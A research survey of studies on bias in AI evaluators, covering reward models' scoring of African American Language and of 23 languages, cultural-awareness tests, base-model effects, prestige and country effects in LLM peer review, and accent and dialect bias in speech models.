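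Earlier work on peer review addresses the question more directly. In *AI-assisted peer review*, Checco, Bracciale and colleagues (2021) trained a model on 3,300 conference papers and their review scores, and used it to look for biases in the reviews. *Can We Automate Scientific Reviewing?* (2021) compared human reviews with those written by an AI system. The system treated non-native English speakers more favourably than the human reviewers did on clarity, but less favourably on originality. An audit using only an overall score could have missed both differences, because they partly cancel out.

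An audit of the journal-tier models could begin with a swap experiment. Auditors would write several versions of the same pitch and change only the country studied, or only the style of English. The models give a probability for each tier, which the auditors could combine into an average:

expected tier = 4 × P(exceptional) + 3 × P(strong) + 2 × P(fair) + 1 × P(limited)

If changing Ohio to Kenya moved ten percentage points of probability from exceptional to limited, the expected tier would fall by 0.3. The auditors would run the same test on the base model to see whether the penalty existed before training. They would also show the pitches to experts from several countries, with each expert seeing only one version of a pitch. A larger penalty from the model than from the experts would suggest that the model had amplified their bias or acquired bias from another source.

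To find out whether the labels caused the penalty, the auditors would need to change them and retrain the model. For example, experts could rate articles from regional journals without knowing where they had appeared, and the auditors could replace the journal tiers in the training data with these ratings. If the penalty shrank and nothing else had changed, the original labels must have caused at least part of it. Retraining could take little computing power, since one of the smaller models took about an hour to train on a single graphics processor. Gong and colleagues have also published their test pitches, journal tiers and analysis code.

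The auditors could retrain Scientific Judge on pairs of papers whose authors work in the same country, so that an author's country no longer helps to predict the winner. They could also train a model on an equal number of randomly chosen pairs, to check whether any change came from the matching or just from having less data. This would take more computing power, since Tong and colleagues used 64 graphics processors even for their medium-sized models.

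The auditors would need to choose pitches carefully, because some questions make sense only in one country. A study of Kenyan mobile banking, for example, can't simply become a study of Ohio. Even when the country can be swapped, editors might argue that research on a large economy interests more readers. The auditors would have to decide in advance whether a score should reflect audience size or only the quality of the idea.

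## Tests of reward models across dialects, languages and cultures

Several teams have tested reward models, the evaluators that developers use to train chatbots, by giving them matching texts in different dialects or languages and comparing the scores. The scores often differed, though not always in the direction that a simple prejudice against minority speakers would predict. Most teams tested finished models, but one also trained its own.

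### African American Language

Mire and colleagues compared African American Language (AAL) with White Mainstream English (WME), the variety of American English that schools and employers usually treat as standard. They took 1,843 items from RewardBench, a public test for reward models. Each item has a question, a better answer and a worse answer, and they used software to translate all three into AAL. Ten rules changed the grammar, turning "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" into "What my partner iPhone PIN?", and ten more changed spellings to reflect AAL pronunciation.

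All 17 reward models in the study gave the better answer the higher score less often on the AAL versions. Accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points, with a range of 1 to 7, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. In the item about the PIN, one model correctly scored a refusal above an answer that supplied a PIN when the text was in WME, but did the opposite when it was in AAL.

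The lower accuracy on AAL items suggests that the models were worse at telling good AAL answers from bad ones. A fixed penalty for the dialect would not explain the drop, because both answers in an AAL item are in AAL, so the penalty would lower both scores equally and leave their order unchanged. Mire and colleagues think a lack of AAL examples in the training data may be part of the reason. They used a classifier that estimates, from 0 to 1, how closely a text resembles AAL. The models' public training data scored between 0.05 and 0.08 on average, compared with 0.39 for AAL texts by human writers.

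The accuracy figures are also reliable only if the better answer is still better after translation, which the team checked only informally. For some RewardBench items, the designers paired an answer from a strong model with one from a weak model and counted the strong model's answer as better, so those labels don't record a human choice.

To look for a penalty, the team compared the scores of the same text in the two dialects, using the translated RewardBench answers and 2,365 human-written pairs, mostly AAL tweets and their WME rewrites. They also tested which dialect scored higher when the question was in AAL.

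| Texts compared | Models scoring WME higher | Models scoring AAL higher | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-translated answers | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Human-written texts | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| Machine-translated answers to AAL questions | 17 | 0 | 0 |

For the machine-translated answers, the gap ranged from 0.44 to 1.03 on a standardised scale where 0.5 is conventionally considered medium and 0.8 large. For the human-written texts, it ranged from 0.34 in favour of WME to 0.65 in favour of AAL.

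Flaws in the translations could explain part of this disagreement. In earlier work, AAL-speaking linguistics students rated the output of the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but 3.01 for naturalness. The published samples include "abat" for "about" and "inclusify" for "inclusive". A reward model might give lower scores to such spellings in any dialect. The study could have tested this by scoring WME answers with an equal number of random misspellings, but it did not.

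The human-written texts have a different weakness, which is that most are tweets that answer no question, whereas reward models learn from chatbot answers to questions. The team had to leave the question blank, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how this affects the scores. A model might penalise AAL in a chatbot's answer, where the dialect is rare in its training data, but not in a tweet. Testing models on chatbot-style answers written by AAL speakers would help to show whether this happens.

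The user's dialect had little effect on the models' preference for WME answers. Averaged across the 17 models, the advantage of a WME answer was 0.62 when the question was in WME and 0.57 when it was in AAL. A model that rewarded replies in the user's own dialect would have favoured the AAL answer to an AAL question. These tests used the same machine translations, so unnatural spelling may have lowered the AAL scores here too.

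It is also unclear what a fair reward model should do. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. Some speakers may want a chatbot to understand AAL without imitating it. Scoring WME answers higher would suit these speakers, but lower accuracy on AAL text would still disadvantage them.

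Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, changed only the dialect of the question. Ten reward models scored the same correct answers to reasoning problems written in standard English and in AAL. Eight of them gave significantly different scores, but the direction depended on the task. On average, answers scored higher on algorithm problems when the problem was in standard English, and higher on logic and planning problems when it was in AAL. All of these differences were small, at most 0.25 on the standardised scale. These results are evidence against a uniform penalty whenever AAL appears in a conversation. They are compatible with the larger effects that Mire and colleagues found, because the translated answers in that study were themselves in AAL.

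### The same answer in 23 languages

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested four reward models and four prompted evaluators on the same questions and answers in 23 languages, using the English RewardBench and professional translations of it into 22 other languages. The prompted evaluators rated each answer from 1 to 5.

The same answers received different scores in different languages. The prompted evaluators' average ratings ranged from 3.20 in Italian to 3.71 in Hindi. The reward models gave their highest average scores to answers in Greek, Hebrew, Arabic and Hindi, and their lowest to answers in English. Languages with less text on the web generally scored higher. For reward models, a language's average score had a Spearman correlation of -0.81 with its share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. A value of -1 would mean that ranking the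 languages by score exactly reversed their ranking by amount of text.

Zhou and colleagues class all 23 languages as high- or middle-resource, with Hindi and Arabic among the high-resource ones. The pattern might not extend to lower-resource languages such as Yoruba or Khmer, which the study did not include.

Developers usually check reward models by their accuracy at ranking pairs of answers, and this check can miss the problem entirely. Suppose that a reward model gives these scores to the same two answers in English and in Hindi:

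| Language | Better answer | Worse answer | Lead of the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2 | -1 | 3 |
| Hindi | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The model ranks the answers correctly in both languages. The better answer also leads by the same margin in each, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a 95% chance of winning in both. But a developer who discards every answer that scores below 0 would reject the worse answer in English and keep it in Hindi. With a threshold of 3, the developer would keep the better answer only in Hindi.

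Zhou and colleagues set one acceptance threshold for all languages, at the median score. Averaged over the four reward models, the acceptance rates of the most and least favoured languages differed by 43 percentage points on the hardest chat questions and by 37 points on safety questions. Even where a model ranked more than 95% of pairs correctly, the rates differed by up to 34 points.

One reward model, built on Llama, ranked 93% of the English safety pairs and 87% of the Ukrainian ones correctly. It accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. In one pair, the worse answer accepted the premise of a loaded question about why free speech leads to hate speech. It scored -4.51 in English, which was below the threshold, and 3.57 in Ukrainian, which was above it. A developer who used such a threshold as a safety filter could let through more harmful answers in Ukrainian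 than in English. (Separate thresholds for each language would narrow the gap, but they have weaknesses of their own.)

In the chat category, another of the reward models ranked 97% of pairs correctly in English but only 56% in Hebrew; random guessing would get 50%. *mR3* likewise reports that existing reward models do worse in other languages than in English. A reward model can give higher scores and still be less accurate, because accuracy depends on the order of the scores rather than their level.

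They may even have the same cause. Zhou and colleagues analysed scores only for the worse answer in each pair, because these varied more than scores for the better answers. A model that has trouble detecting faults in Hindi would score bad Hindi answers too high. It might also fail to recognise good Hindi answers and score them too low. The spread of scores fits this explanation, as it was widest in English (a standard deviation of 5.92) and narrowest in Persian, Turkish and Hindi (about 4.7). The study is therefore good evidence that the models score poor answers in these languages too high, but weaker evidence that they favour the languages in general.

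Human raters are probably not the reason a reward model scores one language higher overall. If the model learns from pairs in which both answers are in the same language, adding two points to every Hindi score does not change its predictions of which answer raters will choose. The model therefore cannot learn from their choices how Hindi scores should compare with English ones. The difference in level must come from something else, such as the base model or the way training on one language affects scores in another. Raters could influence it directly only if they compared answers in different languages or rated each answer separately.

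### Why less familiar languages might score higher

Zhou and colleagues suggest that evaluators are more generous when they are less certain. A model trained on little Hindi may be less able to distinguish good Hindi answers from bad ones, and so may score them by a looser standard.

To test this, they measured how surprising each answer was to a reward model's base model. A language model assigns a probability to each *token*, the word or piece of a word that it processes as one unit. The surprise of an answer is:

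surprise = -(log P(token 1) + log P(token 2) + ... + log P(last token))

An answer made of unlikely tokens has a high total surprise. Because the content was the same in every language, the researchers take a higher total to mean that the language was harder for the model. Across the 23 languages, average surprise had a Spearman correlation of 0.81 with average score.

Total surprise rises with the number of tokens in an answer, and models split less familiar languages into more tokens. For one reward model, the total was 9,441 in Hebrew and 3,603 in English, but the average per token was nearly identical (33.97 and 33.52). Nearly all of the difference therefore comes from the number of tokens, which works out at roughly 280 per answer in Hebrew and 107 in English. The reward model might be responding to length, much as some essay scorers give longer essays higher marks.

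Zhou and colleagues argue that the total is still the right measure, because splitting a text into more pieces is a sign that a language is unfamiliar. They also tried measures that do not use token probabilities. One reward model predicts five qualities of an answer, and the disagreement among those predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with the model's average score for each language. For two of the prompted evaluators, the researchers collected five judgements of each answer and measured how much the judgements varied in meaning. This variation had correlations of 0.65 and 0.68 with the average scores.

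Uncertainty cannot fully explain the pattern, though. When the researchers accounted for how surprising each answer was, its language still helped to predict its score. And if uncertainty raised scores, more surprising answers should also score higher within a single language. On the hardest chat questions, they scored higher in all 23 languages with one reward model but lower in all 23 with another.

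AAL is another problem for the theory. Elle found that all nine base models in a separate test predicted AAL less well than standard English with the same meaning. If uncertainty always raised scores, AAL should have scored higher than standard English in every test by Mire and colleagues. It scored higher with nine of the 17 models on human-written texts, but with none on machine-translated answers. Reward models may treat Hindi as a language with its own standard but AAL as faulty English, though nobody has tested this.

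### Cultural knowledge and values

A reward model could score every language on the same scale and still misjudge what is appropriate in a given culture. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a test covering ten cultures, each represented by one language. Its 8,576 questions cover everyday knowledge, values, safety, and language such as idioms. An evaluator must pick the one suitable answer out of four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

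The researchers produced the suitable answers by giving language models accurate reference material about the culture, and the unsuitable ones by giving them material about the wrong culture. Human annotators checked 200 questions per culture, with more than 80% agreement. The best evaluator, a prompted version of Alibaba's Qwen3, chose correctly 76.5% of the time, and the best of the trained reward models did so 73.0% of the time. Questions about values were the hardest.

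Accuracy was generally higher in languages with more available text, but English had no consistent advantage. Qwen3 scored 83.4% in German, 71.5% in English and 69.9% in Arabic. Unlike in the study by Zhou and colleagues, the questions differ between cultures, so an evaluator may score lower in Arabic because it has learned less about Arab cultures or because the Arabic questions are harder.

Zhang and colleagues then examined what the scores depended on, using 100 everyday-knowledge questions each for Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. In some versions of an answer they changed the key cultural fact, which should affect the score. In others they kept the fact but rephrased the answer, removed the name of the culture or switched the language. Changing the fact had the largest effect on scores from the best of five trained reward models, but scores from the other four changed more with the superficial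 edits.

In a test of consistency, the researchers kept each question in its original language and translated the answer into ten languages. They measured how far a translated answer's score moved from the score of the answer in the question's own language:

consistency = exp(-k × |difference in score|)

Identical scores give a consistency of 1, and larger differences bring it closer to 0 at a rate set by the constant k. Better reward models were generally more consistent, but every model's consistency varied with the language of the question. The best model was fairly consistent when the question was in Chinese, while two others gave higher scores to answers in English.

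A bias towards English seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues, who found that English received the lowest scores. But Zhou and colleagues translated both the question and the answer, whereas Zhang and colleagues translated only the answer. A model could score conversations entirely in Thai above those entirely in English and still score an English answer to a Thai question above a Thai one. Similarly, in the dialect tests, WME answers scored higher even when the question was in AAL. The two translation studies also used different questions and mostly different models, so they may have found different biases. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the mix of languages in the base models' training text causes the inconsistency, but they did not test this by training models on different mixes.

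Research on values often compares reward models with surveys. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) placed reward models on a map that political scientists use to compare countries. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. The models systematically favoured answers matching secular and self-expressive values, such as giving little importance to God.

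Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found a rather different result when testing seven older reward models on questions from American opinion polls. The models' scores were closest to the opinions of people from the American South and people with less formal education. The order of groups from closest to furthest was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, so the pattern was not limited to one developer.

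This may be weaker evidence of the models' opinions than it seems. Elle converted each model's scores into probabilities for the possible answers and compared them with how often each group chose each answer. If a model scores the answers nearly equally, their probabilities will also be nearly equal, and the model will look closest to whichever group's members disagree most with each other. Neither study compared the models with the people who labelled their training data, so neither can show whether the models copied those people's values.

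### Base models as a source of bias

The reward models that preferred "Love" or "Freedom" as the greatest thing ever were part of a wider pattern. Christian and colleagues tested how ten leading reward models built on Gemma or Llama scored different words as answers to 54 versions of a question about the best or worst thing ever. Psychologists associate these words with two kinds of value. *Agency* concerns individual achievement and includes words such as "success" and "freedom", while *communion* concerns relationships and includes "love" and "friends".

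When the question was about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. On average, the Gemma-based models' ten highest-scoring words included five about communion and none about agency, while the Llama-based models' top ten included 3.7 about communion and 2.3 about agency. The original Gemma and Llama models, before they were turned into chatbots or reward models, showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words.

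These reward models came from various developers, who may have used different preference data. To remove that difference, the researchers trained a small Llama model and a small Gemma model on the same preference pairs with the same settings. The gap was widest at the start of training, narrowed early and then levelled off, and it never closed with about 77,000 pairs.

In further runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a different collection, the Llama and Gemma models reached similar rankings only at roughly 100,000 pairs. Qwen, a third base model, favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma, and the reward model built on it still differed from both of the others after 100,000 pairs.

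Another team's Llama- and Gemma-based reward models still differed markedly after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. The team used a training method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, and this method may also have preserved the base model's values.

These gaps concern agency and communion rather than dialect, so a dialect bias might fade more quickly in training, or more slowly if the preference data contain little of the dialect. The researchers also trained only small models, with two or three billion parameters, although larger versions of the original Llama and Gemma models differed more from each other.

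Still, the result shows that a bias in a reward model doesn't have to come from its human raters. The experiment can't identify the source of biases that the models share, such as lower scores for AAL from both Llama- and Gemma-based models. Those could come from the raters or from the text used to train both base models.

Other studies also suggest that the base model influences a reward model's scores. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models slightly favour text written by their own base model, even after accounting for the preference data. The data also had an effect, since reward models trained on preferences collected for a model called Tulu favoured Tulu's answers more. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, two reward models built on the same version of Llama had moderately similar patterns of scores across languages (a correlation of 0.59), while the patterns of some pairs with different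 base models were almost unrelated.

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) compared 24 reward models' results on RewardBench with their tendency to favour stereotypes. Models that did better on RewardBench were better at avoiding stereotypes about race and religion, but not those about gender and profession. The link for race and religion appeared between reward models built on different families of base models, but not between those built on the same family. Improving a reward model's general accuracy may therefore do little about its stereotypes if the base model stays the same. But these are correlations, and the higher-ranked models also tended to be newer and larger.

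There is some direct evidence that the dialect difference exists before preference training. In Elle's test, the nine base models' average loss per token was about 0.56 higher for AAL than for standard English, which means they typically gave the next token in an AAL text only about 57% of the probability they gave in the standard version. In related chatbot versions of these models, Elle could also identify a problem's dialect from the model's internal activity with at least 99% accuracy. A reward model built on them would therefore have the information to treat the dialects differently, whether or not raters taught it to.

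### What the preference labels may have added

Human choices could still contribute to dialect bias. The toxicity studies showed that raters can mistake AAL for hostility, and people who compare chatbot answers may make the same mistake. But the preference data seem to contain very little AAL, so raters have had few chances to compare AAL and WME answers. If raters usually prefer answers with conventional grammar and spelling, a model could also learn to penalise AAL, even if none of them had judged it.

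Several of the reward models that Mire and colleagues tested were trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which OpenAI's GPT-4, rather than people, rated the answers. Any dialect bias in those ratings came from a prompted AI evaluator.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used a method that could help to separate these possibilities. It compared how strongly a stylistic feature, such as length or vagueness, was associated with the labels in the training data, with people's choices between specially written pairs of responses, and with reward models' choices between the same pairs. If a feature affects the models' choices more than people's, the models rely on it too much. If it is also associated with the training labels, the models may have amplified a pattern in those labels.

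The same method could test for dialect bias if auditors had enough pairs in which raters had chosen between AAL and WME versions of the same answer. They could train one copy of a base model on those choices and another on choices by raters who speak AAL. If the two reward models scored AAL differently, the raters must have caused the difference. Neither Mire and colleagues nor Elle trained any models, so how much of the bias comes from human raters remains unknown.

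## Experiments that change only the author, the affiliation or the way of speaking

Researchers can test whether an AI evaluator reacts to who wrote something by giving it the same work several times and changing only the author's name, university or dialect. These are swap experiments, like the earlier ones on human reviewers and reward models, but most test prompted evaluators, which usually give higher scores to work attributed to a prestigious university. The effects of gender, race and country are less consistent, and some large models favour people from poorer countries.

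The effect of a cue is a difference between two averages:

effect = average score of the texts with the cue - average score of the same texts without it

A human reviewer who received the same manuscript twice would probably notice, so researchers usually show each reviewer one version, chosen at random. Only chance can then give one version stricter reviewers, and with enough reviewers a consistent gap in ratings must come from the detail that was changed. A language model keeps no memory between separate requests, so researchers can send it every manuscript with every name and university, which cancels out differences in quality between manuscripts. The model's answers still vary randomly, but repeating the requests averages this out.

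### Famous and little-known universities

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, act as editor and reviewer for ten articles from *PNAS*, a leading multidisciplinary journal. They combined each article with 40 invented author names and four real universities, which were Harvard, Stanford and a little-known public university from the same state as each. The model judged every combination 50 times on each of five tasks. At first it could identify who had really written six of the ten articles with the names removed, so the researchers altered titles and abstracts until it no longer could.

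Listing a little-known university as the affiliation lowered the model's quality scores by 1.0% when the model acted as editor and by 0.6% when it acted as reviewer. As editor, the model gave scores that were 0.5% lower in the physical sciences, 1.1% lower in the biological sciences and 1.7% lower in the social sciences. As reviewer, it recommended rejecting 7.2% of manuscripts from little-known universities and 6.7% of those from famous ones, a barely significant difference (p = 0.045).

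Gender and race changed average scores by 0.3% or less. Relative to men, women received 1.6 percentage points more recommendations to reject at little-known universities than at famous ones. This difference remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, but most of the other combined effects of identity and prestige did not.

Howell and colleagues also emphasise that showing an author's identity cut recommendations to reject by 1.7 percentage points compared with anonymous manuscripts. This estimate is less certain than the size of the experiment suggests, because the model gave 80,000 answers about named authors on this task but only 500 about anonymous manuscripts. A rejection rate based on 500 answers can have a margin of error of up to about 2.4 points.

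The prestige effects are small, but *PNAS* had already published all ten papers, so few were near the threshold for rejection, where a slightly lower score would matter more. *Justice in Judgment* (Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) used a more typical set of papers, 252 submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR, half of them accepted. The study gave each paper an invented author from one of eight highly ranked or eight lower-ranked universities, and nine models rated the paper from 1 to 10.

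The researchers recorded the whole-number rating that the model gave and an expected rating, which is the average of the possible ratings weighted by their probabilities, like the expected tier described earlier.

Suppose a model gives a paper from a famous university a 10% chance of a 5, a 70% chance of a 6 and a 20% chance of a 7. When the same paper comes from a lesser-known university, the model gives it a 20% chance of a 5, a 70% chance of a 6 and a 10% chance of a 7. The whole-number rating is 6 both times, but the expected rating falls from 6.1 to 5.9.

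For the accepted papers, comparisons between the two kinds of university came out as follows:

| Model and rating | Highly ranked university scored higher | Lower-ranked university scored higher | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, whole number | 25.2% | 7.4% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, whole number | 15.3% | 6.2% | 78.5% |
| Ministral 8B, whole number | 4.3% | 1.5% | 94.2% |
| Ministral 8B, expected | 68.6% | 26.6% | 4.8% |

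All nine models favoured the highly ranked universities. Vasu and colleagues suggest that training models to behave acceptably may have hidden a preference that still appears in the expected ratings. But rounding to a whole number would hide small differences in any model, however it was trained. The percentages also measure only how often one university scored higher, not by how much. A gap of 0.01 points counts as a win in the expected ratings, so 68.6% could reflect a large preference or a tiny, consistent one.

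To estimate the practical effect on acceptance decisions, the researchers set a threshold for four models that matched the conference's acceptance rate of 31.7%, based on ratings of papers without author information. With Gemini, adding a highly ranked university lifted 16.7% of rejected papers above the threshold, and adding a lower-ranked one lifted 10.3%. Some accepted papers also fell below the threshold, 10.3% with a highly ranked university and 17.5% with a lower-ranked one. The gap between the two kinds of university measures the effect of prestige better than either figure alone, because naming any university helped papers with one model and hurt them with others.

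A senior author usually did better than an undergraduate, and an author with 100 publications at top venues did better than one with none. Gender had mixed effects. Mistral Small gave women's names higher ratings more often than men's, while Llama 3.1 8B tended to do the opposite in its whole-number ratings. GPT-4o-mini rated women's names higher slightly more often in this study, but scored women 0.2% lower when acting as an editor in the *PNAS* study. The studies used different papers, names and instructions, and gender effects this small may depend on such details. Both studies found the preference for prestigious universities.

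### Where the preference for prestige comes from

Howell and colleagues suspect that the preference for prestige comes from associations in the training data. They asked a related model, GPT-4.1-nano, to write CVs for the same invented researchers. It gave those at famous universities more publications and citations and gave them tenure more often, although tenure is actually more common at less research-intensive universities.

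This shows that language models associate famous universities with success, but it is weak evidence about what caused the lower review scores. The CVs came from a different model, and a strong association in one task need not affect judgements in another. In the CVs, 54.6% of men and 31.1% of women had tenure, yet gender hardly affected the review scores.

### University, country and journal

Famous universities are often in rich countries, so a model that favours MIT over a university in Ecuador could be reacting to the university's fame or to its country. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, tried to separate these two effects. In three experiments totalling 4,320 requests, they asked four models to score candidates from 0 to 10 in 30 scenarios covering graduate admissions, hiring, business loans, health research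 grants and public policy.

The first experiment compared MIT with three Latin American universities. Candidates from MIT scored 0.30 points higher than identical candidates from the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.42). Changing the candidate's name from John Smith to Juan Carlos Rodriguez or Omar Al-Hassan made no significant difference, and the average scores for those two names were slightly higher than for John Smith.

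The second experiment used a famous and a little-known university from the United States and from Latin America:

| Location | Famous university | Little-known university |
|---|---|---|
| United States | MIT: 7.76 | Framingham State: 7.47 |
| Latin America | UNAM, Mexico: 7.53 | Guayaquil, Ecuador: 7.45 |

The average gap between the columns, which measures the effect of prestige, is 0.185 points (0.093 to 0.275). The average gap between the rows, which measures the effect of country, is 0.126 (0.037 to 0.218). Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache conclude that prestige matters 1.5 times as much as country, but their data don't establish this. The prestige effect minus the country effect equals the gap between UNAM and Framingham State, which is 0.058 points and not statistically significant (-0.072 to 0.186).

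In the table, MIT scored well ahead of the other three universities, which were within 0.08 points of each other. The models may have reacted mainly to MIT's exceptional fame, which would produce both a prestige effect and a country effect. Testing several universities in each cell would show whether either effect is more general.

In the third experiment, candidates had published either in *Nature* or in *Neutrosophic Computing and Machine Learning*, a little-known journal that Leyva-Vázquez edits. Publishing in *Nature* raised scores by 1.94 points, almost six times the effect of being affiliated with MIT instead of Guayaquil (0.34). It also reduced the gap between the two universities from 0.53 points to 0.15. The models may have treated the *Nature* paper as stronger evidence of ability when it came from Guayaquil, or scores near 8 may have left little room for MIT candidates to rise.

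This comparison is less clearly a test of bias, because a *Nature* paper is some evidence of ability and the models had no manuscript to evaluate. But neither the journal nor the university seems very relevant to a decision about a business loan.

### Requests from richer and poorer countries

A different kind of decision can reverse the bias. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) had five models play a professor who receives requests for a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or the professor's own CV. The models approved every request when they handled them one at a time. The researchers then made the models choose between two otherwise identical requesters, one from the Global North and one from the Global South.

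The experiment covered 2,560 pairs of countries, each in both orders. Order strongly affected the smaller models' choices. Llama chose the first person 95% of the time when that person came from the Global North and 55% of the time when they came from the Global South. Averaging over the two orders largely removes the order effect.

"Global South" was a broad category that included rich countries such as Qatar and Singapore, which allowed the researchers to separate region from income. They fitted this formula for each model:

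log-odds of choosing the Global South = a + c × log₁₀(income of South/income of North) + effect of order

Here, income means a country's GDP per person. When two countries have equal incomes, their ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so *a* alone measures any remaining preference for a region.

| Model | Chose the Global South | Estimate for countries with equal incomes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8% | 60% |
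| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.5% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 74.8% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2% | 11–13% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 14.9% | 11–13% |

The three large models mostly favoured the poorer country. When incomes were equal, Claude had no clear regional preference, Gemini leaned slightly towards the South and GPT-4o towards the North. The two small models favoured the North even at equal incomes. AlDahoul and colleagues note that the two groups of models differ in size, training data and safety training, so the experiment can't show which of these caused the split.

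These results are compatible with the small advantage that candidates from US universities had in the study by Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache, where the models scored each candidate's merit separately. A professor with one article to give away might reasonably choose the person with the worse library, and limited resources were often the reason given in the large models' answers. Being from a poorer country can therefore lower a person's score for merit and also make them seem more in need. Llama 3.1 8B, which was tested in both studies, leaned towards the richer country each time, though not significantly when it scored candidates.

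### Accents

In Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025), the information scientist Allison Koenecke said that many Fortune 100 companies use HireVue, a tool that automatically transcribes and scores recorded job interviews. Such software may transcribe some accents less accurately, so an accent could lower a candidate's score even if the system scores only the transcript. HireVue told Axios that its assessments help ensure that candidates are judged on job-related grounds.

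Newer models can take in sound directly. University of Washington researchers tested models from Google and OpenAI on speakers who all read the same script. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports that the models scored American and British speakers higher than Chinese and Nigerian speakers in interviews and tests.

When different people record the same script, their recordings can still differ in speed, hesitation and microphone quality. Having one person record it in several accents would remove most of these differences, though an imitated accent may sound unnatural. As with grammar errors in essays, a penalty for speech that is hard to understand may be fair in a test of English but not in most job interviews.

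In *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation*, Kim, Yoo and colleagues paired identical audio with different faces and had models rate the speaker's language proficiency. Because the audio was the same, any effect of the face on the rating must be an error. The pattern of bias differed between English and Korean.

The size of an accent effect also depends on the task. *VIBE* (2026) tested models that process speech on five open-ended tasks, including giving advice and reviewing candidates. In recordings by 24 speakers, its measure of how much answers differed by accent averaged 8.25 for advice and 1.97 for candidate review. The models ranked similarly from most to least biased in a second set of recordings with different accents and scripts (a correlation of 0.76), so the differences between models are probably not due to the particular recordings used.

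The language of the instructions can also matter. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on the same recordings with instructions in English and in Chinese. The model's bias in judging competence reversed from +35.8 to -41.4. An audit in English alone would have missed this reversal, which shows that the model cannot have learned one fixed preference that it applies to every speaker.

### Stereotypes about dialects

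Sociolinguists have run swap experiments on speech since the 1960s. In the *matched guise* technique, listeners rate recordings of one speaker saying the same thing in different accents, often without knowing that they are hearing the same person. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) adapted the technique for language models by presenting texts in African American Language (AAL) and standard English and asking about the writer. The models were more likely to match AAL writers than standard English writers with less prestigious jobs, and more likely to recommend that they be convicted or sentenced to death.

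When asked directly about African Americans, the same models gave much more favourable descriptions. Training on human feedback had reduced their open prejudice but had no effect on the dialect bias, according to the University of Chicago's *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds*. One explanation is that people rating chatbot answers can easily spot and reject an insult to a racial group, but rarely see a pair of answers that would expose a prejudice about dialect.

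The result is also evidence about where the prejudice started. If it was present before training on human feedback, that feedback cannot be its original source, and the most likely source is general text. Human raters can still add their own dialect bias, as the earlier studies of toxicity labels suggest.

AAL and standard English differ both in social prestige and in the race a reader is likely to infer, so comparing them cannot show which difference affects a model's judgements. To separate the two, Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji at Dalhousie University added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin to the comparison. If a model penalises writing that suggests a Black author, both Nigerian varieties should do badly. If it penalises low-prestige varieties, Nigerian Standard English should do better than Nigerian Pidgin.

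Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes the design. The researchers wrote 260 groups of sentences with the same meaning in all four varieties and gave them to ten models. The models judged the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate, and the researchers measured how strongly they associated the writer with words such as "reliable" and "shady". A basic comparison of this kind is:

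association = log(P(word after the dialect version)/P(word after the standard version))

A study discussed in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, Smith's (2026) interview with Abdullah, found that models associate different dialects with different stereotypes. A positive result for "shady" means that the dialect makes the word more likely. Abdullah says that ordinary tests of models' answers will miss this bias because it lies in the probabilities of words. The study produced more than half a million scores, but they come from 260 groups of sentences, so they are not all independent.

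Orji argues that if a model responds differently to sentences with the same meaning, only the dialect can explain it. That is true if the versions are equally natural and equally formal. A model could react to the oddness of a sentence that no Pidgin speaker would write, as may have happened with the unnatural spellings in the AAL tests of reward models. Evidence is also needed that the word probabilities affect decisions, because a model that gives "unreliable" a slightly higher probability after Pidgin might still give every applicant the same score.

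*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* covers both steps.

In this 2025 paper, researchers tested which traits models associate with dialect speakers and what decisions the models make about those speakers. They also compared the effects of naming the dialect and using it, which separates open stereotypes from reactions to the writing itself. In *Cultural Identity and Technological Representation in Nigerian News Casting*, Agbeleoba found that GPT-4 scored news texts in Nigerian English lower for professionalism than standard versions and described local features as errors. The study used only four pairs of texts, so the result is more an illustration of the effect than an estimate of its size.

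### Comparisons with human judges

Whether these models copy, enlarge or reduce human bias depends on how people would have judged the same items. Howell and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which of these happened, because no human reviewers rated their manuscripts.

Comparing a model's bias with human bias measured in a different experiment can mislead. In the *PNAS* study, a little-known university multiplied the odds that the model would recommend rejection by about 1.08. Tomkins and colleagues estimated that a top-50 university multiplied the odds of a positive review from humans by 1.58. This gap doesn't establish that the model is less biased, because it judged papers that a leading journal had already published, while the human reviewers judged new conference submissions. The human estimate also has the statistical problems that Stelmakh and colleagues identified.

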